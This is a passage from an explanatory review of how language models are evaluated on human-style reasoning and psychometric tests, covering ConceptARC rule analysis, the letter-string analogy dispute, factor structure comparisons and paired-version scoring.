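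Beger and colleagues judge Gemini's rule against rules based on humanlike abstraction, and call it unintended rather than incorrect. That standard is reasonable for puzzles derived from ARC, because Chollet designed ARC to measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". For these puzzles, reasoning as people do is therefore nearly the same as using the ability the test is meant to measure, though the two could be very different on an algebra exam.

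To apply the generalisation standard, someone has to decide which problems belong to the family. Claude's density rule for stacked shapes works on all the test grids for its puzzle, so it passes if the family is just that puzzle, but fails if the family includes problems with a plus sign lying on top of a square.

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman (2025) describe a similar confusion in research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want or know. Researchers disagree about whether language models have this ability, despite a growing number of tests. Hu and colleagues argue that a major reason is that it is unclear whether models should match human behaviour or the computations underlying it. They add that current tests may not measure theory of mind alone, which makes the results harder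 to interpret.

Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a bag. A model has to predict where Anna will look for them. It could work out that Anna still believes the keys are in the drawer, or it could follow the rule that people look where an object was first. Both methods give the human answer here, but the rule would fail if Anna had watched Ben through a window, because she would then look in the bag. A researcher interested only in behaviour would count either method as a success on this item, while one interested in computation would want to know which the model used.

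### Whether tests have the same structure in people and models

Psychologists can also compare a test's *latent structure* in two populations, meaning the unobserved variables, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tasks or questions correlate. In the simplest case, a single factor accounts for all the correlations, and each task has a loading that shows how closely its scores follow the factor. The expected correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 predict a correlation of 0.56. If the same tasks produce different factors in people and models, the tasks may not measure the same thing in both.

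*CogBattery* (2026) made this comparison for cognitive tasks, using 54 models from 23 families and several human cohorts. Two factors were enough to explain the variation shared across the models' scores, and one of them was related to scores on many kinds of task. In an analysis of only 12 key scores, one factor was enough.

The researchers also tested whether five predefined groups of tasks corresponded to separate abilities in the models. If they did, a model's scores on some tasks in a group should help predict its score on another, beyond what its overall performance predicts. Adding this information reduced the prediction error by 3.02%, but the uncertainty interval ran from −5.85% to 6.01%, so there may have been no improvement. Of the 600,600 possible ways to form groups of the same sizes, 14.62% reduced the error at least as much.

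The direct comparison with people was also inconclusive. In one cohort, the grouping was clearer in people than in models, but the interval for the difference of 0.180 ran from −0.102 to 0.371, which includes zero. The working-memory correlation was 0.317 in people and 0.076 in models. Noisy measurement doesn't explain the low figure for models, because their scores were highly reliable. In two other cohorts, models had higher correlations than people on five of six pairs of tasks, but the difference was statistically reliable for only one pair (0.44 against 0.06). *CogBattery* therefore gives no firm evidence that models share the human structure or that they lack the abilities it tests.

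Questionnaires give mixed results as well. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined how well models could stand in for people in surveys. On questions about work performance, the models' answers kept the structure found in people's answers. On a 17-item work engagement scale, the average similarity between the human and model structures was 0.859, not far above the average of 0.764 for random comparisons, and only 27 of the 37 models did reliably better than chance. On all four questionnaires studied, a single general factor explained a larger share of the common variation in models than in people.

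The differences are larger for some personality tests. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models on two established questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar constructs in models, and that the constructs may not exist in models.

One reason for such results is that models tend to agree with statements regardless of content. Many questionnaires include pairs such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", which the same person should not endorse equally. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which averages for the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated in models (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% in models' answers.

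Something other than a trait can also make a model's answers consistent. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models can often tell which construct an item measures from its wording. A model could therefore answer a set of questions about extraversion consistently because it recognised the topic.

Other studies report a closer resemblance. In people, scores on different cognitive tests all tend to correlate positively, which psychologists attribute to a general factor. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found the same pattern in 591 language models on twelve tests, with an average correlation of 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But other analyses cited in *One Capability or Many?*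 used different tests and models and found three or eight factors. *Profiles of Mind* (2026), a preprint, compared people with ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek on tests of cognitive development. It goes further and calls the structure of processes in people and models "highly similar", but four models are too few for a factor analysis of the differences between them.

Even if people and models had identical factors, this would not show that they used the same process, because factors describe how test-takers differ from one another. Suppose that every model used shortcuts on every test and that larger models found better ones. Scores on all the tests would rise together with model size and produce a general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor did correlate at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network. If instead every model used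 the human process equally well, their scores would not differ, so they would show no factors. Latent structure is therefore evidence about whether scores have the same meaning in people and models, but only indirect evidence about how either produces an answer. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, have begun to look for this kind of structure inside the models.

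### Tests made for AI systems

Some researchers want to stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop tests specifically for them. They argue that human tests are calibrated on people, and that no one knows what they measure in anything else until someone has checked. *A validity-guided workflow* makes the more moderate recommendation to keep the psychological constructs but redesign the tests for computational systems. Lin similarly proposes "computational analogs", versions of these constructs that keep their theoretical role but allow for a different mechanism.

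A test can use models instead of people as its reference population. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory estimates the properties of test items and test-takers together. In its simplest form, a test-taker with ability θ has a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>) of answering an item of difficulty *b* correctly, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly they refused requests, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score.

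*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour, even on a questionnaire made for language models.

Abandoning human tests would also make some questions unanswerable, such as whether a model forms abstractions as people do, because answering them requires giving people and models the same problems. A test's structure can also differ between groups of people. *GYROval* points out that an established index of emancipative values lacks an equivalent structure across human cultures, and that researchers disagree about whether comparisons need one. Strictly requiring equivalent structure would rule out some comparisons between people as well.

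Replacing the reference population solves only part of the problem of procedural validity. Item response theory estimates ability from answers alone, so a model using a shortcut that works on every item will get the same estimate as one using the intended rule. A reasoning test made for AI systems would need evidence about process just as much as ConceptARC does.

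## Changing test items to separate shortcuts from the intended rule

Researchers can learn more about how a model reached its answers by changing the test items. They keep the intended rule, change a feature that a shortcut might depend on, and compare the model's answers to the two versions. A model that uses the intended rule should do about as well on both, while one that uses the shortcut should do worse on the changed version.

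### How an altered item exposes a shortcut

An early version of Jiang and Zhai's test about people standing in a line accidentally contained a shortcut. Each prompt listed the people's names, then gave sentences about who was in front of whom. The program that generated the prompts had listed the names in the same order as the line, so a model could answer from the list and ignore the sentences. After training on such prompts, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered at least 99% of questions correctly at every length up to 2,048 people. When the researchers shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to between 62% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The larger Qwen3.5-27B, which had no such training, also scored higher with the names in order (90.5%) than shuffled (77.3%).

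Shuffling the names doesn't change the correct answer, but other edits change it in a way the tester can predict. In the false-belief story about Anna's keys, for example, suppose Ben moves the keys from the drawer to a closed box. If he puts them *in* the box, Anna will still think they are in the drawer when she comes back and looks round the room, but if he puts them *on* the box, she will see them. Although the stories differ by only one word, a solver that keeps track of what Anna can see will give different answers, while one that goes by where the keys were first will answer "the drawer" both times.

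For both kinds of change, the tester needs matched versions of the same underlying problem. If the tester wrote a second set of unmatched problems, a lower score might only mean that they were harder.

Puzzles with worked examples add a complication, because changing the puzzle usually changes the examples too. Suppose a tester gave the colours in the middle-colour puzzle new digits. Claude's rule, which sorted the rarest values by number, might no longer fit the examples, so Claude might look further and find the intended rule. A correct answer to the new version would show that Claude could find the intended rule, but it would be weak evidence of which rule Claude had used for the original answer.

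### The letter-string dispute

The results of such changes can be hard to interpret, as a dispute about letter-string puzzles shows. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles as a simple way to study how people make analogies. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? No answer is strictly correct, but most people say *i j k m*.

In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem. The researchers concluded that it had learned to reason by analogy without training on the task.

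Critics pointed out that the ordinary alphabet is extremely familiar to a language model. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), used a made-up alphabet and increased the step between letters from one place to two. GPT-3 did worse on these problems, but because Hodel and West made both changes at once, the result could not show how much each contributed.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more gradually. They made 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and others that used symbols instead of letters. One alphabet swapped *b* and *u*, so that *b* came after *t*. Under the intended rule, *q r s t* would become *q r s b*, but a solver relying on the ordinary alphabet would answer *q r s u*. The prompt included the alphabet to use. As a check, the researchers asked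 the models which letter came before or after another in the new alphabets, and the answers were mostly right.

On the simplest problems, 263 participants recruited online did about as well with the new alphabets as with the ordinary one. The models did worse with the new ones, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% of these problems right, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 45.2% for GPT-4 and 35.0% for GPT-3.5. The contrast between people and models faded on harder problems, which added changes such as reversing the letters or putting irrelevant ones between them. On the hardest problems, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 scored 19.5%, which left little room for the new alphabets to lower either score.

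Lewis and Mitchell's other experiments had more mixed results. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had also invented a puzzle called a digit matrix, a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last cell blank. In one example, the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 [blank], so the answer is 6. Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random position in one set of variants and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| | Original matrices | Blank in a random position | Symbols for digits |
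|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The symbols made almost no difference, so the models can't have depended much on the particular digits in these problems. But symbols have no natural order, so the symbol set left out puzzles like the example above, where familiar number sequences would help most. Moving the blank lowered both models' accuracy by about 33 percentage points. GPT-4 could still locate the blank in all nine positions of a sample puzzle, so it had probably not misread the layout. One possible explanation is that a blank in the last cell turns the puzzle into continuing a sequence, which language models are trained to do.

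In a third task, solvers chose which of two short stories was the better analogy to another story. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 chose correctly on 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first, but on only 11 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the right story often resembled the original story sentence by sentence, which would let a solver choose it without comparing causes and effects. They rewrote the right stories to remove this resemblance while keeping the chain of events, and GPT-4 seemed more sensitive to the change than people were.

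The original team had by then replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued that the altered alphabets also tested counting. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to work out positions in a list, and language models are known to have trouble counting. The researchers therefore let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions. GPT-4 did about as well as people on the same problems when it could use code, and significantly worse when it couldn't.

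GPT-4 with code still got 50 of 120 problems wrong, but 23 of those errors (46%) fitted another valid rule. In one problem, *x k l y w* became *x y l k w*. The intended rule was to sort the letters into the order of the made-up alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Applied to *h r q a j*, sorting gives *j r q a h* and swapping gives *h a q r j*. Webb and colleagues compare the 46% with 39% for people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data, and see the similarity as a sign of human-like reasoning. Swapping resembles the unintended rules found in ConceptARC, but here it gives a different answer from the intended rule on the test problem, so the solver is marked wrong.

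The improvement with code may have come partly from working step by step, because the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, while the researchers told the version without code to give only its answer. However, one result supports the explanation based on counting. GPT-4 solved only one of ten problems that involved extending a sequence by two places, and that was the only one where it used code to measure the gap in the example.

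The reply makes it more likely that GPT-4 had some ability to reason by analogy. The finding that the models' scores depended on a familiar alphabet still stands, and it matters for predicting how a model will do on unfamiliar material. Both sides studied models from before reasoning models became common, and Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for future work.

### Replacing the digits in ARC puzzles

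Beger and colleagues had found many ConceptARC rules that did arithmetic on colour codes. In a more recent experiment, they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!", "?" and "&" in the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They ran OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.2 twice on each version at medium reasoning effort.

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols | Drop in percentage points |
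|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

The digits are arbitrary labels, so a solver that treated them only as colours should have scored just as well. The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is much larger than the roughly four-point difference between runs. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but suggest that models like GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the usual encoding through training on ARC puzzles, and may also use numerical shortcuts.

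Accuracy may have fallen with symbols because the model had learned to expect a certain digit for the background, because it had been sorting colours by number, or because it finds grids of punctuation harder to read. A third version of the puzzles, with the same ten digits assigned to different colours, would help to tell these explanations apart. If accuracy fell as far as it did with symbols, the model would probably be relying on the digits it had learned to associate with particular colours. If accuracy hardly fell, the more likely cause would be the unfamiliar characters or the model's inability to treat symbols as numbers.

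When symbols replaced digits, GPT-5.2 still solved about 82% as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The digits may have helped, but it could find a working rule for most of these puzzles without them.

### Scoring two versions as a pair

Comparing average scores can hide much of the effect of changing test items, because some of a model's correct answers may become wrong while some of its wrong answers become correct. Jiang and Zhai avoid this by scoring the two versions of each problem together. Their approach, competence-based evaluation, treats a competence as covering a whole family of problems, so a model with that competence should answer correctly regardless of the problem's size or the prompt's wording.

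Their family consists of lines of 4 to 1,024 people. Each problem has an original version and an equivalent one, in which some sentences change from the form "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". The equivalent version also puts the names and sentences in a new random order. For each pair, the model can be right both times, wrong both times or right only once. The proportions of pairs with these outcomes are *R*, *D* and *U*, so

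*R* + *D* + *U* = 1, and mean accuracy = *R* + *U*/2.

*U* is halved because each pair in it contains only one correct answer. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 had *R* = 56.8%, *U* = 32.7% and *D* = 10.5%, so its mean accuracy was 56.8% + 16.35%, or about 73.1%. A model with *R* = 73.1% and *U* = 0 would have the same mean accuracy, but its answers would never depend on the wording, while GPT-4.1's did on nearly a third of the problems. With only four people, *R* was 97.0% and mean accuracy was 98.3%, a difference of only 1.3 percentage points.

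Reporting a separate accuracy for each version would not be enough either. GPT-4.1 scored 77.5% on the original versions with 1,024 people and 68.5% on the equivalent ones. With these accuracies, *R* could be anywhere from 46.0%, if the model never got both versions of a problem wrong, to 68.5%, if it got the original right whenever it got the equivalent right. If success on the two versions were unrelated, *R* would be 0.775 × 0.685, or about 53%, and the actual figure is only slightly higher. The model got the equivalent right about 73% of the time when it got the original right, compared with about 69% overall, which suggests that it did not apply a single rule to both.

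A model's answers vary from run to run even when the wording stays the same, so Jiang and Zhai sent the original prompts twice. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to identical prompts 96.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the two different versions. Reordering the sentences alone left GPT-4.1's accuracy at about 93%, but rewording all of them as well reduced it to 84.1%.

A model that always says "yes" is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone is not a good measure of competence. With eight people, Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to 75.3% of pairs, although its accuracy on the two versions was only 58.5% and 55.0%. The condition for competence therefore requires both answers to be right.

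On lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 was much more accurate when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it scored 77.1% on the original versions and 82.6% on the equivalent ones. It scored 99.4% and 98.8% at medium reasoning effort, and 99.9% and 99.4% at high effort. With 2,048 people, the model at high effort scored 94.0% on the originals but only 65.0% on the equivalents.

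Jiang and Zhai don't attribute GPT-5.4's drop in performance between 1,024 and 2,048 people to length alone, because the method of rewording changed at the same point. In the shorter lines, the reworded sentences all came from one end of the line, whereas in the longest lines each sentence had an independent 50% chance of being reworded. The original versions had no reworded sentences, so their smaller drop is better evidence that length matters.

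The near-perfect scores need the same caution, because a model could answer from a single sentence about one end of the line. That works at every length and in both wordings, so a model that did it without mistakes would have *R* = 100%. Asking about two people several places apart in the middle of the line would remove this shortcut.

### Ten test grids for one rule

Another way to separate shortcuts from the intended rule is to keep the worked examples and add more test grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts. The software stores each puzzle's rule as a small program, so it can produce any number of grids for the same rule. The paper's test set, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids.

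Qwen3.5-27B, the best language model tested, solved 63.48% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. On a test with one grid per puzzle, many of these partial successes would count as full ones.

If the model had an independent 63.48% chance of answering each grid correctly, it would solve all ten grids in about 1% of puzzles (0.6348<sup>10</sup>) and almost never fail all ten. In fact, it failed all ten in about 7% of puzzles, so its successes cluster by puzzle. It seems to find a rule that works for every grid in some puzzles and no rule that works at all in others.

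The remaining 70% of puzzles, where the model solved some grids but not all, are harder to explain. A shortcut that fits the three examples but only some of the test grids would produce this pattern. Occasional mistakes in applying the intended rule would also produce it. A solver that applied that rule correctly to 90% of grids would get all ten right in only about 35% of puzzles (0.9<sup>10</sup>). The model also answered each grid in a separate response, so it had to work out the rule again every time and may have found different rules for different grids. The 23.17% therefore doesn't estimate how often the model understood a puzzle.

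Faulty puzzles are unlikely to be the main cause. Reviewers initially found problems in 6.2% of the puzzles, which the researchers corrected. Between them, the tested models solved all ten grids in 68.88% of puzzles, so the three examples contained enough information in many of the cases where Qwen3.5-27B failed.

Mondorf and colleagues tested whether three examples are too few to rule out shortcuts. They trained VARC, a small network with about 18 million parameters, on the worked examples alone. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.59% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles. When they retrained it with 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4% of the same test grids right and solved all ten in 58.3% of puzzles, more than any of the language models. If its errors were independent, a network with that accuracy would solve all ten in only about 8% of puzzles.

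The 24 examples would have ruled out many rules that fitted the first three, so we would expect this result if VARC had been learning shortcuts or partial rules. But they also gave the network eight times as much practice applying each rule, which could explain the result too. Because VARC learned these puzzles by training on them, the experiment doesn't show that a language model would gain as much from 24 examples in its prompt.

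### When the change itself makes a test harder

The counting problem in the letter-string dispute is an example of what Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) call auxiliary task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it targets. Hu and Frank argue that these demands can hide abilities that smaller language models have. Webb and colleagues compare the problem to one that arises in testing young children or animals.

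In the accuracy formula, removing a shortcut lowers *s*, the success rate without the intended rule, while an added demand lowers *a*, the success rate in applying it. Both changes can reduce accuracy by the same amount. Suppose a model finds the intended rule on 80% of items, always applies it correctly, and gets half of the other items right by a shortcut. Its accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Making the shortcut useless would reduce this to 80%. Accuracy would also fall to 80% if a change left the shortcut intact but caused mistakes on one in eight of the items where the model had found the rule, since 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 80%.

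Limits on the length of an answer can have a similar effect. Jiang and Zhai gave Qwen3.5-27B up to about 24,000 tokens to reason about their ordering problems. When it finished, it was right 100.0% of the time on the original versions and 99.6% on the equivalent ones. Counting unfinished answers as wrong reduced these figures to 87.0% and 79.1%. Gemma-4-31B had only 20 tokens to answer "yes" or "no". On lines of 128 people, it began writing out its reasoning instead of answering on 29% of the original prompts and 84% of the equivalent ones. Nearly all the answers it did give were correct. A tester who saw only the scores might mistake either result for a failure to recognise the same problem in different words.

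Comparing models with people helps identify demands that affect everyone, but not those that are easy for people and hard for models. People stayed accurate with the altered alphabets, for instance, but models may still have done worse because they had trouble finding positions in a list. A more direct control is to add the demand while leaving the suspected shortcut in place. For the letter strings, this could be a step of two places in the ordinary alphabet. If a model also did badly on that, the familiar alphabet would be a less likely explanation for its original score.

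Whether a demand is incidental also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Counting is incidental to a test of analogy, but ConceptARC's counting puzzles are meant to test it. On ConceptARC-100, Qwen3.5-27B got only 33.30% of the grids right on the counting puzzles, compared with 83.27% on those about the centre of something. The format may have contributed to the low counting score. The original ConceptARC usually shows a count as a separate bar, while ConceptARC-100 draws coloured bars or stripes over the input grid, which Mondorf and colleagues suggest may be harder and less familiar to the models.

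A steady score after a change can also be misleading. The altered items may have appeared in the model's training data. To check for this, Webb and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second made-up alphabet and found nearly the same accuracy. The change may also have left the shortcut intact. A tester doesn't always have to guess the shortcut in advance. Jiang and Zhai noticed a problem with their ordered lists of names before they knew what it was. But the same shuffling and rewording could not have revealed the shortcut about the two ends of the line, because that shortcut works equally well in every version.

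## Asking models to state the rule they used

Asking a model to state its rule is a more direct way to find a shortcut than changing the test items, but the reply is hard to check. Tests like ARC supply the correct grids without the rules behind them, as *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out, so someone has to read and judge each rule.

Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rules they used on ConceptARC, and they know of no earlier ARC study that analysed such rules. A jump in ARC scores had made it more pressing to find out how models reached their answers. The best program in the 2024 ARC competition solved about 54% of a hidden set of puzzles. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of another set at low reasoning effort and 88% at high effort. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough", but the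 scores were based only on the output grids.

### How the study worked

Each of ConceptARC's 480 items consists of a task's worked examples and one test grid. The researchers gave every item separately to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, once as text (with digits for colours) and once as images. The prompt asked for a short answer containing the transformation rule in words and the final grid, so the rule was part of the model's answer, not taken from its chain of thought.

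In some conditions, the models could also write and run Python code. o3 ran at low and medium reasoning effort, while Claude and Gemini had a 16,000-token reasoning budget, which roughly matches o3's medium setting. Most of the analysis concerns medium effort with Python available, and the model figures below come from that condition unless otherwise noted.

A grid counted as correct only if every cell matched and the model used the requested format. The format requirement excluded some grids that Claude had solved. Accepting other formats would raise Claude's accuracy in text without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%, the largest change for any model. With Python, it would rise from 55.0% to 59.2%.

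The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. A *correct-intended* rule fits the worked examples and uses the concept the puzzle's designers intended. A *correct-unintended* rule fits the examples without using that concept, and an *incorrect* rule fails to fit at least one example. They set aside rules that were missing or too unclear to judge. They checked the rules against the worked examples, not the test grid, so a model can state a correct-intended rule and still get the grid wrong, or state an incorrect rule and get it right.

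### Four answers to one puzzle

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each input grid contains several coloured shapes, and the output is the same grid without the top and bottom shapes. A participant and Claude, which was given the puzzle as text, both stated correct-intended rules. The participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was nearly the same, to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep everything in between.

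Gemini's rule was to find all the connected shapes, sort them by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits all the worked examples, so it is correct-unintended, although it gave the wrong output for the test grid. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size. This doesn't fit all the examples, so it is incorrect.

If a new grid had three shapes of 4, 2 and 6 cells, from top to bottom, the three rules would give three different outputs.

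| Rule | Class | Shapes removed | Shapes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top and bottom shapes (participant, Claude) | Correct-intended | 4 and 6 cells | 2 cells |
| Remove the two smallest shapes (Gemini) | Correct-unintended | 2 and 4 cells | 6 cells |
| Remove all shapes of the smallest size (o3) | Incorrect | 2 cells | 4 and 6 cells |

A model can state an incorrect rule and still have its answer marked correct. Beger, Fu and colleagues give an example in *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a poster about o3 alone. The intended rule was again to remove the topmost and bottommost shapes, but o3's rule was to delete every coloured region that touches the edge of the grid. o3's rule fails on two of the worked examples, but its output grid was correct.

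In another puzzle from the poster, the solver lists the colours of a figure from the outside to the inside. o3 listed them from most to least frequent, which fits the examples. An outer ring often has more cells than the area inside it, but not always. In a seven-by-seven square with a border one cell wide, the border has 24 cells and the area inside has 25, so o3's rule would put the inner colour first.

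### Agreement between graders and between runs

Deciding whether a rule uses the intended concept takes judgement. One team member classified each rule using the designers' rule for reference, a second reviewed the decision, and the whole team discussed any disagreement. To measure how much the classifications depended on the grader, four team members independently classified 192 rules. For each of 48 items, these included one rule from each model and one from a person. On average, pairs of graders agreed on 84.8% of the rules.

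Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most rules fall into one class. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.70. With 84.8% observed agreement, this implies a chance level of about 49%, so the graders covered 70% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. That is respectable for a judgement of this kind, though it leaves about one rule in seven on which two graders differ.

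Graders could make models look worse than people if they consistently judged the models' rules more harshly. Random disagreement between graders can't do this by itself, because it adds noise to every group of rules. Hiding the source of a rule from graders would be difficult, since the models often mention digits and the participants mention colours.

The models' rules also vary from run to run. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 items, in text without Python. Overall rates were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of the items. Two runs of o3 agreed on the class 68.1% of the time, compared with about 47% if o3 had picked classes at random with the same overall frequencies. So the rule o3 states depends partly on the puzzle and partly on the run. Because of this variation, the percentages for all 480 items are much more dependable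 than any single example.

### What the rules add to the scores

In text, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than people's 73.0%. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was unintended (20.9%) or incorrect (6.3%). The proportion was about the same for Gemini, at 27%, and lower for Claude, at about 19%.

These percentages cover correct grids only. To estimate *c*, the share of all items on which a model found the intended rule, one has to include its wrong grids and use the formula given earlier,

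accuracy = *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*s*,

where *a* and *s* are the success rates with and without the intended rule. o3 stated an intended rule for 72.7% of its correct grids and 9.4% of its wrong ones. Therefore

*c* = 0.756 × 0.727 + 0.244 × 0.094 ≈ 0.550 + 0.023 = 0.573,

*a* = 0.550 / 0.573 ≈ 0.96,

*s* = (0.756 − 0.550) / (1 − 0.573) ≈ 0.48.

The values of *c*, *a* and *s* in the table are calculated here in the same way from the published percentages. Beger and colleagues do not report *a* or *s*. The calculation assumes that a model found the intended rule if it stated that rule. Rules that graders couldn't classify are counted as not intended.

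| Model and input | Accuracy | *c* | *a* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% | 96% | 48% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46% | 95% | 31% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57% | 77% | 25% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40% | 51% | 15% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 14% | 28% | 3% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 23% | 19% | 2% |

For o3 in text, accuracy overstates competence by about 18 percentage points. When o3 stated an intended rule, it almost never misapplied it, and when it didn't state one, it still got nearly half of the items right.

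In text, Claude had the lowest accuracy of the three models, but it stated the intended rule as often as o3 and more often than Gemini. Its accuracy was about 20 points lower than o3's. Roughly half of that gap comes from Claude's mistakes in producing the grid, some of which were only format errors, and the other half from its lower success rate when it didn't find the intended rule. Claude's accuracy is close to *c*, the rate at which it stated the intended rule, only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. If all its unclassified rules were intended, its *c* would be about 64%.

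In the same data, intended and unintended rules both fit all the worked examples, but the intended ones were much more likely to carry over to new grids. In text, o3's intended rules led to a correct grid 96% of the time and its unintended ones only about 55% of the time. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Part of the difference may arise because models use unintended rules more often on harder puzzles.

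Unintended rules were also more common for some concepts than others. When the puzzles were given as text, an average of about 30% of the rules that fitted a concept's examples were unintended, but the share was 71% for puzzles about which shape lies on top of a stack. Few of the models' rules for those puzzles mentioned stacking. The next highest shares were 52% for puzzles about cleaning up a noisy picture and 45% for those about horizontal and vertical.

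Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium did not clearly make its rules more humanlike. In text without Python, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.1%, but the share of items with an intended rule barely changed, from about 54% to 55%. Unintended rules rose from about 21% to 28%, and incorrect ones fell from about 25% to 17%. The extra effort seems to have helped o3 find some rule that fitted the examples, whether or not it was the intended one. With Python, the same increase raised the share of intended rules from about 48% to 57% and left the share of unintended ones almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single run, so both patterns are uncertain.

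### Right rules and wrong grids in images

With images, accuracy instead underestimates how often the models identified the intended rule, because all three stated it more often than they got the grid right. o3 stated the rule 40.0% of the time and got the grid right 29.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that 10.8-point gap is 6.2 to 15.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Claude's gap was 7.5 points and Gemini's was 17.7.

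The researchers judged that misreading the images contributed to failures on 49% of o3's items, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 most, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the images.

Having to produce a large grid also makes a puzzle harder. Counting puzzles often need only a short row or column as the answer, and o3 answered 80.0% of them correctly when they were presented as text, compared with 61% for people. Puzzles about cleaning up a picture require the solver to reproduce nearly everything in the grid except the noise, and o3 answered 46.7% of those correctly, compared with 89% for people. The cleaning puzzles also led to many unintended rules, so copying alone doesn't explain the low score.

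### Words for objects and words for cells

Beger and colleagues also compared the vocabulary of the rules, which doesn't require anyone to classify them. They listed twelve terms for objects, such as "shape", "line" and "triangle", and eleven terms for parts of a grid, such as "cell", "row", "value" and "index". A program then counted the rules that contained at least one term from each list. The count covered 2,456 rules from people, 363 from o3, 290 from Gemini and 261 from Claude. All of these rules accompanied correct grids, and the models' rules all came from tasks presented as text.

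People's rules were much more likely than the models' to contain an object term and less likely to contain a grid term. The difference held within each class of rule. The models used object terms notably less often in their unintended rules than in their intended ones, but people did not. This suggests that people and models depart from the intended rule in different ways. When each of the 16 concepts was given its own word list, people used words for the relevant concept more often than the models did on 13 of them, sometimes by a small margin.

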